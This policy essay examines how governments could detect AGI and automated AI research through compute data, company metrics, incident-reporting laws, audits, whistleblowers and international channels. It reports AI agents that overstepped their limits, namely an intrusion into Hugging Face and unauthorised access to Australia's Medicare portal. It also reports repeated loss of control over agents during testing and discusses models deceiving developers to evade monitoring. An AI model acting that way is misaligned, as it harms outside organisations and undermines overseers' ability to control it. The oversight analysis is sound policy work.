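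The distribution of compute can distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose internal agents used 1 of the original 8. If all the added compute went to agents, they now use 11 of the 18, or 61 percent. If it all went to training, they still use 1, or less than 6 percent. The capital share is 90 percent in both cases.

The capital share can also stay the same while automation advances. If the developer had spent 18 on compute and raised its staff bill to 4.5, perhaps because AI made good researchers more valuable, the share would have remained at 80 percent. When the share is already high, even a large increase in compute spending raises it only slightly. With a staff bill of 2, going from 90 to 95 percent would mean raising compute spending from 18 to 38. A regulator would do better to ask for the amounts spent on compute and staff as well as the percentage.

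Chan and colleagues say that governments could receive the data as industry-wide totals, which would protect trade secrets. But totals could hide the most important case for AGI, in which one company changes how it does research. If five equally large developers each gave 10 percent of their compute to internal agents, and one of them raised its share to 60 percent, the industry average would rise only to 20 percent. To officials, this would look like a modest general increase. Totals may be adequate for the public, but an agency trying to spot the first AGI needs figures for each company.

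### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index. It rates research work on a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4 the AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led less than 1 percent of Anthropic's AI research work in February and 26 percent in August. Claude did not reach AL5 in any area the company measured.

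Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, and used its own models for the ratings. The index may therefore give too little weight to work that people rarely write about, and a model might consistently overrate or underrate its own contribution. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges both the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. The rise is so large that it is probably real despite these weaknesses, but they make the exact figure hard to compare with anyone else's.

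According to the same release, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect. Of the more than a billion decisions from August that Anthropic analysed, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or over 20,000 in total. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached a person. The size of the oversight gap can't be established from these figures, because they show how little human attention each agent receives but not how much it needs.

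OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claims that the company has reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday in the research organisation. Because this figure measures running time, an agent that spends all day on a failed approach adds as much to the total as one that spends all day solving the problem.

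Other figures in the post suggest that people still matter a good deal. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of the agents' output. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI points out that its supply of compute had also grown, so agents may not account for the whole increase.

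OpenAI also reported the effect of restricting work on its most capable model, Astra, in August. In the training work the company analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent in the following week. Researchers moved much of that computing power to other models, which offset about 85 percent of the fall. An official who saw only the total would hardly have noticed the restriction, which is a good argument for collecting detailed data on how compute is distributed.

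### How much faster research has become

The share of work that AI leads and the hours it runs do not measure how fast research progresses. If Claude instantly completed the 26 percent of work it leads and everything else took as long as before, Anthropic's research would run about 1.35 times as fast (1 / (1 − 0.26)). Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, so the gain could be larger, but the slowest human tasks still limit it. Human code review had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder.

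Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but did not yet believe it was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

That finding may already be out of date. The website Globaia, citing an assessment of Anthropic that METR published on 5 November, says METR estimated that progress at one lab had about doubled. METR reportedly added that the public had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. Although METR had access to the company, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities before METR reached conclusions on it.

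Estimates based on code are also unsettled. Anthropic said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, each researcher's output at least doubled under every economic model he tried. Others at METR disagree with him, and Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Even if Kwa is right about individual researchers, the company's progress may have sped up by less, because its researchers share a limited supply of chips.

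Staff surveys have their own problems. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report on the dangers of automated research and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the company's case. METR objected to the sample size, framing and coarse questions of the report's staff survey, and its own earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers are hard to get. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially long before AI automated all of it. A government agency that waited for full automation could therefore miss most of the acceleration.

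### Numbers without a limit

Even with all these figures, an official would still need to know which values were too high. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, observe that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed thresholds at which its published metrics would trigger limits. The index would not require Anthropic to change anything if Claude led 60 percent of the company's research next year.

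The companies' safety frameworks define levels of research capability in words. Chan and colleagues quote a threshold in Anthropic's policy that involves compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". The reported doubling has a different baseline, which is how fast research would move without AI. If progress had become harder, AI could double the speed of research and still leave it short of twice the 2018–2024 pace.

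Numerical thresholds for automated AI research are hard to set. In a survey of 25 AI researchers that Bodkin and colleagues cite, 14 ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, but many doubted that anyone could define an effective red line for it. One said that the more concrete the line, the more "decoupled" it becomes from the danger. The think tank IFP nevertheless proposes setting thresholds for particular research activities and moving resources elsewhere when a company exceeds them.

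Bodkin and colleagues would instead base the limit on human understanding. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as a completed experiment or a change to how a model is trained. The people responsible explain it without help from AI, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. Together, they must thoroughly understand the design and how the code behaves, and be familiar with the main findings. They need not explain the model's behaviour in more depth than the field currently can.

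If staff fail an audit, they stop developing that piece of work, and the company holds back any release that depends on it until they have fixed the problem. A unit that keeps failing loses its authority to release anything and has to withdraw the affected releases. Because the audits only sample the work, they should cost far less than reviewing all of it. Bodkin and colleagues also expect staff to check AI output more carefully when they know an auditor might ask about it.

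They have some evidence that people are checking code less closely. In leading open-source AI projects, the volume of code has risen while human reviewers have left fewer comments per line. They also quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who says he barely looks at raw code anymore. The first finding is only suggestive, because fewer comments could partly mean that the code needs less correction.

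Comprehension audits would give companies a result with an agreed consequence, which the fourteen metrics lack. A government could use audit results to measure the oversight gap, but it would still need separate figures on compute and pace. A team could understand every change it made and still double the pace of AI progress, leaving governments with less time to prepare. Auditors would also need enough expertise to tell real understanding from a well-rehearsed explanation.

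### What existing monitoring would have registered

By Anthropic's count, the share of its AI research led by Claude rose from almost none to about a quarter between February and August 2026. Most government monitoring would barely have detected the change. Anthropic would have given the same answer in both months to a business survey question about whether it used AI. Training notifications and data-centre registers would not have shown the change either, because they don't record how a developer uses its chips.

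Public benchmarks had little room left to show a change. Success rates on CORE-Bench, which asks a model to reproduce a published study from its code and data, rose from roughly 20 percent in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later. Time horizons were near the limit of what METR could measure. A harder test would have helped, but it would still have measured what a model could do for a developer rather than the question of interest, how the developer was using it. Product tests would also have missed any unreleased model.

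Companies already have the missing information, since they need much of it to pay their staff, schedule their chips and control their agents. OpenAI says that it and other companies should be required to publicly track their progress towards AI that improves itself. Until a legal duty to report internal use covers these figures, each developer can choose what to count, when to publish and whether to change its method between releases. As a result, a government could have years of reports and still be unable to tell whether research had accelerated.

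## How information gets from developers to governments

CSET notes that developers may keep new capabilities secret from competitors and hesitate to report harmful incidents that would damage their reputations. Governments can still get information through voluntary agreements, legal duties, employees and outside auditors.

### What companies share by choice

The voluntary testing agreements and Executive Order 14409 can give officials a developer's model to run, but neither gives them regular reports on accidents or on how the developer uses AI in its own research.

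On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a promise about how companies check themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control: each company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the results.

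The information therefore goes up to the company's own directors, and none of the four layers sends it to a government. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, so a government that obtained the findings might struggle to compare companies.

Most of the promised measures were not yet in place in early December. After meeting the signatories on 3 December, the White House announced that they had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The signatories also committed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and would "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date. The Accord may lead companies to discover more problems, but officials would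 hear about them only if a company chose to report them or another rule required it.

### What the law requires

California passed the first American law to require such reports. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and its main duties fall on companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 operations. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a transparency report for each new model they deploy. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so a developer that keeps a model for its own researchers does not have to publish a transparency report on it.

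The state gets some information about those models through a confidential channel. Every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that they choose and tell the office about, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a secure portal for these summaries and for incident reports.

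The summaries come closer to monitoring for AGI than any other part of SB 53. But they summarise the company's own assessment, and the law does not specify which figures that assessment must include. A developer could report that its internal models pose no catastrophic risk without mentioning that they now do half of its research.

Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The definition covers four kinds of event:

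- Someone gains access to a model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and a person is hurt or killed.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and a person is hurt or killed.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

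A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or evading control.

New York and Illinois largely copied this design but shortened the deadline. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. The act gives developers 72 hours and lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers must also identify themselves and their owners to the department before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and must share the cost of administering those filings, as Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing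 for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July, adds yearly independent audits. The Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks* gives a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents to two state bodies. The law's quarterly risk summaries begin in 2028, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois Policy SB 315* (2026).

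| Law | Who receives incident reports | Normal deadline | What it covers of internal use | Yearly independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | Risk summaries, by default every three months | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Incident reports state whether internal use was involved | No |
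| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | 72 hours | Quarterly risk summaries from 2028 | From 2028 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Unclear for research-only models | No |

The European Union has stronger powers to request information from developers. Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, sets deadlines ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's parameters.

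Under the AI Act, the European Commission can seek information from a developer without waiting for an incident. It can demand documents and further information, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and ask for access to the source code. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce these powers with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

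An EU official who suspected that a developer had automated its research could therefore ask the developer directly, if the Act covered the model. A California official would have to wait for the next quarterly summary, which might not mention it. Even the Commission has to suspect something before it can ask, because it can't request a document about a system it has never heard of.

### Two incidents in the summer of 2026

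The attack on Hugging Face tested these channels. It took place on 11–13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. OpenAI made a public announcement on 21 July, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The public therefore learned of the attack from Hugging Face, and OpenAI says it did too.

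Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state decided the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The definition makes this unsurprising, since nobody is known to have been hurt and the damage was apparently far below $1 billion. The clause on deception fits better, but it requires a materially higher catastrophic risk, which a company or regulator could dispute. New York uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, and Illinois closely follows California's definitions, so their shorter deadlines might not have applied to the attack either.

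A shorter deadline would have made little difference. If the attack had been reportable, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report it under California's rule, or until 23 July under a 72-hour rule. OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly before both dates. The delay came earlier, because OpenAI didn't discover that its agents were behind the attack until nine days after it began.

News of the other incident took far longer to reach a government. On 18 June an OpenAI agent opened files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. Depending on when in August it found out, OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to detect the incident and the remaining 10 to 40 days to notify the government.

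Under a 72-hour rule, Australia would have found out 7 to 37 days sooner. It would still have waited at least 47 days, because the deadline starts only when the company knows. Better records of what agents do, and faster review of them, would probably have saved more time than any deadline in the three state laws.

SB 53 would also have sent the report to the wrong place, Cal OES, which may pass it to the federal government and state agencies. The law imposes no general duty to tell a foreign government or a company whose systems an agent has entered, even though they are the ones who can change the passwords and check what was taken.

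California eventually learned more by investigating. On 16 November its attorney general sued OpenAI under the state's consumer-protection and public-nuisance laws. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. The figure comes from the company's own reports to the state, and International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that it does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

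The complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages. OpenAI replies that it has published detailed technical and independent reports and has engaged constructively with the attorney general. No court has ruled on the claims. The state got the number four months after the attack by using a general power to investigate businesses, although its AI law had been in force all year.

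The obvious fix is to require companies to report any case in which a model gains unauthorised access to an outside system, whether or not anyone is hurt. Views on this have moved quickly, as OpenAI's position shows. In June, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed a federal duty to report incidents involving "deployed models", which might not have covered an attack by experimental ones. By August the company was asking California to expand the safeguards in SB 53, according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026).

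A wider definition of "incident" would make incident reports a better early warning of dangerous behaviour, but still not a good way to notice AGI. A model could take over most of a company's research and get excellent results without causing any accidents, so the company would have no incident to report.

### How quickly reports go out of date

Regular reports can cover changes that cause no accident, but their value depends on how often they arrive. The table uses the retesting formula, 2^(r/d), where r is the time between reports and d is the time it takes capability, measured by time horizon, to double. Most of the table assumes a doubling time of four months, slightly shorter than UK AISI's estimate for cyber tasks. The last column assumes a much faster pace, which automated research might produce.

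| Time between event and report, or between reports | Growth if capability doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every month |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 1.02-fold | 1.07-fold |
| 15 days | 1.09-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 84 days (the Medicare case) | 1.6-fold | 7-fold |
| 3 months | 1.7-fold | 8-fold |
| 6 months | 2.8-fold | 64-fold |
| 12 months | 8-fold | 4,096-fold |

At the slower pace, a quarterly report gives officials a tolerable picture, but an annual one does not. At the faster pace, a quarterly report would be as out of date as an annual one is now. The largest numbers in the last column shouldn't be taken literally, since no trend is likely to hold at that speed for a year. But growth far below 4,096-fold would be enough to catch a government unprepared.

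Against this standard, California's three-month default is reasonable for now, but allowing other schedules is a weakness. If a company reported every six months, almost threefold growth could occur between summaries. The public gets much less information, because from January 2027 Cal OES will publish one anonymised report a year on the incidents it has reviewed. An incident could therefore be almost a year old before legislators in other states read about it.

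Shortening the interval for everyone would produce many reports in which nothing had changed. A better design would keep the quarterly report and require an extra one whenever a measure changed by a set amount. For instance, a company might have to report within a week if the share of research compute used by its agents rose by ten percentage points. Reports would then become more frequent when research sped up, without a new law.

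### Employees who speak up

An employee may notice a problem that reporting forms don't cover, or that managers have decided not to report. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for taking such concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern through it, and share the disclosures with directors and officers at least quarterly. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

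Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that the protection applies only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That leaves out contractors, consultants, external auditors and most engineers. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking, but much of what would worry an employee about AGI is legal. In a public letter that CSET quotes, current and former employees of AI companies argued that ordinary whistleblower protections fall short because many of the risks "are not yet regulated".

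Suppose an engineer on the training team sees that agents have taken over most of the work and that nobody reviews it any more. SB 53's special whistleblower protection does not cover her because she isn't responsible for incident risk. Even a covered colleague would need reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken SB 53 or that its activities posed a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. A sudden acceleration in research might not meet either condition.

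Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists stronger internal reporting duties among the law's distinguishing features. CSET proposes giving employees a secure line to a federal body such as CAISI when they see a company breaking its public commitments or threatening national security. It also suggests paying whistleblowers, as other sectors do, because speaking up can end a career. Payment might attract exaggerated claims, so the body would need staff able to check them.

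Employees with legal protection may still not feel free to talk. In its complaint, California accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, and the company has yet to answer in court. AGI would also limit what employees could report. If AI agents did most of the research, fewer employees would understand it well enough to know that something was wrong.

### Auditors and embedded evaluators

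Outside auditors can check what a company reports. From January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the findings. Advocates wanted the same requirement in California and New York, but both states dropped it from their laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. MultiState sees the delay before the Illinois requirement takes effect as time to build the expertise that auditors will need. A capability that doubles every four months would grow about 23-fold in the 18 months between the governor's signature and that date.

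These audits test whether a company follows the law and its own published framework, so a company could pass even if its framework measures research automation badly. OpenAI recognised this problem in its June proposal, which recommends periodic technical assessments alongside yearly compliance audits. The assessments would cover a company's most capable internal systems, how well it monitors them, and its progress towards AI that improves itself. Assessors certified by CAISSI would carry them out and send CAISSI their findings. This would fill much of the gap in today's reporting, but Congress would have to create the scheme first.

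An auditor who visits once a year can miss what happens between visits. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the company for a longer period. An embedded evaluator might notice within days that staff had stopped reviewing code or that a new internal model had doubled the pace of experiments. Unlike someone reading a quarterly summary, the evaluator could also ask why.

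How much this helps a government depends on terms that the pledges let the companies set. An evaluator who needs permission to contact officials will be least useful when the company and the evaluator disagree about a danger. An evaluator the company can dismiss at will has a reason to stay on good terms with it. METR's November assessment of Anthropic, which relied on access by invitation, produced an estimate of the research speed-up that no government had published, but Anthropic could still drop one of the planned checks.

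A government could fix the main weaknesses by writing a few terms into law. The law would give evaluators the right to report directly to a named agency, bar the company from removing them without that agency's agreement, and give them routine access to incident logs and unreleased models. Long postings are risky because people who share an office with a development team tend to adopt its view of what is normal. Rotating evaluators between companies would reduce that risk but spread knowledge of trade secrets more widely.

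### Objections to sharing more

Companies worry most about trade secrets. To protect them, SB 53 lets companies redact the documents they publish, provided they keep the originals for five years, and exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblowers' reports from public-records requests. These protections address the worry about competitors well, but CSET points out that disclosure lets outside experts respond too, and that too much official secrecy can cause mistrust between countries. Detailed figures can stay confidential while broad trends, such as whether AI's share of research is rising quickly, become public.

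Confidential figures can still leak, and a government file describing every leading developer's internal models would be valuable to foreign spies. Cal OES must restrict its reports on developers' internal use of models to staff who need to see them, but New York, Illinois and Brussels are collecting similar material, so several files will need protection. California and New York both allow companies to meet their incident-reporting duties through an approved federal standard instead, which could reduce the number of copies. But federal policy is still mostly voluntary, so the states currently have few federal standards to approve.

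The objection about burden is weaker. When California passed SB 53, the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, complained that companies would have to prepare for "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms", as the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) reported. But a model attacking an outside company has not been hypothetical since the summer of 2026. The critical-incident form is also short, requiring the date, a plain description, the reason the event qualifies and a note on whether internal use was involved. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* makes a better case for restraint, arguing that a law limited to disclosure leaves companies free to experiment with safeguards. That is more an argument against prescribing safeguards than against asking for more information.

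Critics of the industry complain instead that companies shape the rules they report under. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, describes SB 53 as weakened by technology lobbying. Experts also move between policy research, industry and government. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, lists one author who has since joined Anthropic, an adviser who has joined OpenAI and another author who now works at Cal OES. Such moves don't prove bias, and an agency that refused to hire anyone with industry contacts would have few people who could understand the reports. Fixed legal duties help because an agency entitled to information has less need to stay on good terms with a company.

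The hardest problem with a reporting duty is that it can discourage developers from looking for incidents. Every deadline in these laws starts when the company learns of an incident, so a developer that barely monitors its agents has little to report and breaks no deadline. Monitoring them carefully may also give the state evidence for a lawsuit. OpenAI told NPR that California's suit appears to single it out for a problem every major lab has identified, and other companies may conclude that it is safer to find fewer problems.

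Legislators could protect companies from penalties for what a prompt and honest report reveals, while keeping them liable for the harm itself. Companies would also need a legal duty to look for incidents, so that they couldn't avoid reporting by failing to check. The law could require developers to record everything their agents do outside a closed test, keep the records and search them on a fixed schedule. Investigators could also use the records to reconstruct an incident that everyone had missed at the time.

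## Watching AI programmes in other countries

California can subpoena OpenAI, and the European Commission can demand a developer's documents. Neither can compel answers from a foreign military laboratory or from a company that does no business in its territory. A government has to follow those programmes through what their developers publish, what they can't hide and what its intelligence services discover.

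*Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a report from RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, explains why watching other countries' AI programmes would matter more with AGI. A country that used AGI successfully could outproduce its competitors and gain large military advantages. Its rivals would want to know early, but it would have good reason not to tell them.

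### What outsiders can find out

| What a government needs to know | Public evidence | What intelligence services could add | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Released models, published test scores | Results of internal tests | How good the best unreleased model is |
| Compute | Chip sales, satellite images, power use | Smuggling routes, military purchases | What the chips are doing |
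| Talent | Research papers, job moves, recruitment | Who works on which project | How much the staff rely on AI |
| Secret state projects | Unexplained construction or procurement | Budgets, orders, human sources | Whether a project exists at all |
| Theft of model weights | Company disclosures, court cases | Signs of a break-in, intercepted files | How many copies exist and who runs them |

Compute leaves the most evidence, but some of that evidence is disappearing. Export licences can show who bought American chips, but not what a Chinese factory sells to a Chinese buyer. Negele and colleagues describe Beijing as speeding up its efforts to build its own supply chain. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), President Trump said in November that he wanted to sell China only "older chips", and acknowledged that China could make its own. Restricting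 sales may slow a rival, but it also leaves American officials with fewer sales to track.

The movements of researchers can reveal an AI project even when its facilities are hidden. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. A similar halt in publication would be a weaker clue today, because AI companies already keep their methods secret for commercial reasons. A better clue might be several well-known researchers leaving different companies for an employer that announces nothing.

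The theft of an unreleased model could suddenly erase a country's lead. The thief would need enough chips to run the model but wouldn't have to repeat the research or training. Satellites would show nothing unusual. The victim's security staff would be the most likely to notice, so a government's knowledge of a foreign programme could depend on a domestic company reporting a break-in. California's SB 53 requires such a report only if someone is hurt or killed.

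### What open-weight models reveal and hide

Testers who download a Chinese open-weight model can remove its safeguards and retrain it. They can also repeat their tests a year later with better tools, because they still have the original weights. Allies can share the testing, as Britain and the United States did when they assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3.

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones. This is only a rough guide to China's position, since some open-weight models come from other countries and some Chinese models are closed. UK AISI found that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind the leading model on cyber tasks. If time horizons on those tasks double every 4.7 months, as the institute estimated in February, the leading model's horizon would be 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as theirs.

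Both estimates compare models that developers have released. Suppose a Chinese release matches an American one L months later. If the American developer had used its model internally for u months before releasing it, and the Chinese developer had done the same for c months, the real gap between them is

G = L + u − c

If a Chinese developer releases a model four months after a comparable American one, the actual gap depends on how long each developer waited before release. If the American developer waited six months and the Chinese developer waited one, the American developer was nine months ahead. If the waits were reversed, the Chinese developer was one month ahead. The public record would be the same in both cases. A secret state project would never appear in the comparison because it releases nothing.

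The downloaded file also leaves out most of the model's history. Testers can count its parameters, but they also need the number of training tokens to estimate training compute. Using the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, a model with 100 billion parameters took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train if it used 5 trillion tokens, and 1.2 × 10^25 if it used 20 trillion. A high test score can also mislead testers about the developer's ability, because a developer that trained its model on an American model's answers may be good at catching up but much less able to move ahead alone.

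### Governments without a frontier developer

For most governments, every frontier AI programme is in another country, sometimes an allied one. Negele and colleagues define strategic awareness as the ability of European and national institutions to monitor frontier AI, and they conclude that Europe's is limited and uneven. Officials often depend on outside sources, which makes technical claims hard to check. European companies can't fill the gap, because they estimate that European models are six to twelve months behind American and Chinese ones. Germany, the EU's largest economy, doesn't take part in key international forums on AI safety.

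This finding comes from a review of roughly 300 documents rather than a survey of ministries. The core review covered only publications in English, so it may have missed work that continental governments describe in their own languages. It also stopped in November 2025. The May 2026 paper, *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, has the same content without the executive summary, so neither version reflects the Commission's new power to fine developers or last summer's containment failures.

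Negele and colleagues want the President of the European Commission to commission an AGI Preparedness Report, modelled on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. Someone with exceptional political authority and technical credibility would lead a small expert team, finish within months and present the results to the EU's heads of government. The report would set out which AI capabilities Europe could buy from partners and which it had to control itself. It would also cover shocks to employment, new security threats and Europe's position on international rules, and would separate decisions for EU institutions from those for national governments.

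The proposal is to produce a report before starting any large programme, because Europe might otherwise invest too early in the wrong technology or fail to secure access to systems it turns out to need. This is reasonable, but a report covers only one point in time. The Draghi report took about a year, and a capability that doubles every four months grows eightfold in that time. The proposal would do more for readiness if the report team left behind a permanent unit to keep its findings current.

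Such a unit could learn a good deal from allies, though they would choose what to pass on. Britain publishes some of UK AISI's results, and could share others confidentially if its agreements with developers allowed it. Negele and colleagues suggest that Europe could bargain for access to foreign models, because only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. They doubt that this gives Europe much influence in practice, given the political sensitivities.

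A government can also learn about AI systems by buying them. A contract for a hospital AI system could require the supplier to share its test results, report incidents and give notice before changing the model. Several small states buying together could probably get better terms than one buying alone. But a supplier has little reason to tell its customers about a model it doesn't intend to sell.

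The EU's AI Act applies to American and Chinese developers that put models on the European market, though it may not cover models they use only for research. A developer could also delay a European release to avoid the Commission's questions. KJZZ reports that President Trump does not intend to let American companies build data centres outside the United States. If he follows through, European officials will have fewer new sites to inspect at home.

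Governments can also watch their own networks. Better logging on Australia's Medicare portal might have revealed the OpenAI agent's intrusion long before the company reported it.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

China and the United States have started direct talks about AI. During Trump's visit to China in May, the two presidents agreed that their governments would hold talks, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first round took place shortly before 24 September, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). After a summit in Washington that week, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

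*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly the same except that the American one covers "SI incidents" and the Chinese one "AI incidents". Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) adds that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use the term SI. The difference is harmless while American law treats the terms as equivalent. If Congress adopted a narrower definition of super intelligence, the two governments could understand the channel to cover different systems.

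They also have to decide what would trigger an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the one at Medicare would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. Triolo's broader test would give more warning, but each government would have to admit to many more mistakes.

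Triolo points out that both countries would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. So far the United States has only state laws of this kind. Companies would also have to detect incidents quickly. If OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI had taken as long to trace them, Washington could not have explained the attack until a week after it ended. By then, Beijing might have decided the attack was deliberate.

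US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to share good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents counted or what should happen after an alert.

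Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also reports Xinhua's more general account, in which Xi called for AI to remain under human control. The next day Trump announced that the two countries would create "joint guardrails", but KJZZ found no details of what they would contain or how they would apply. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the military understanding will work. The leaders were due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

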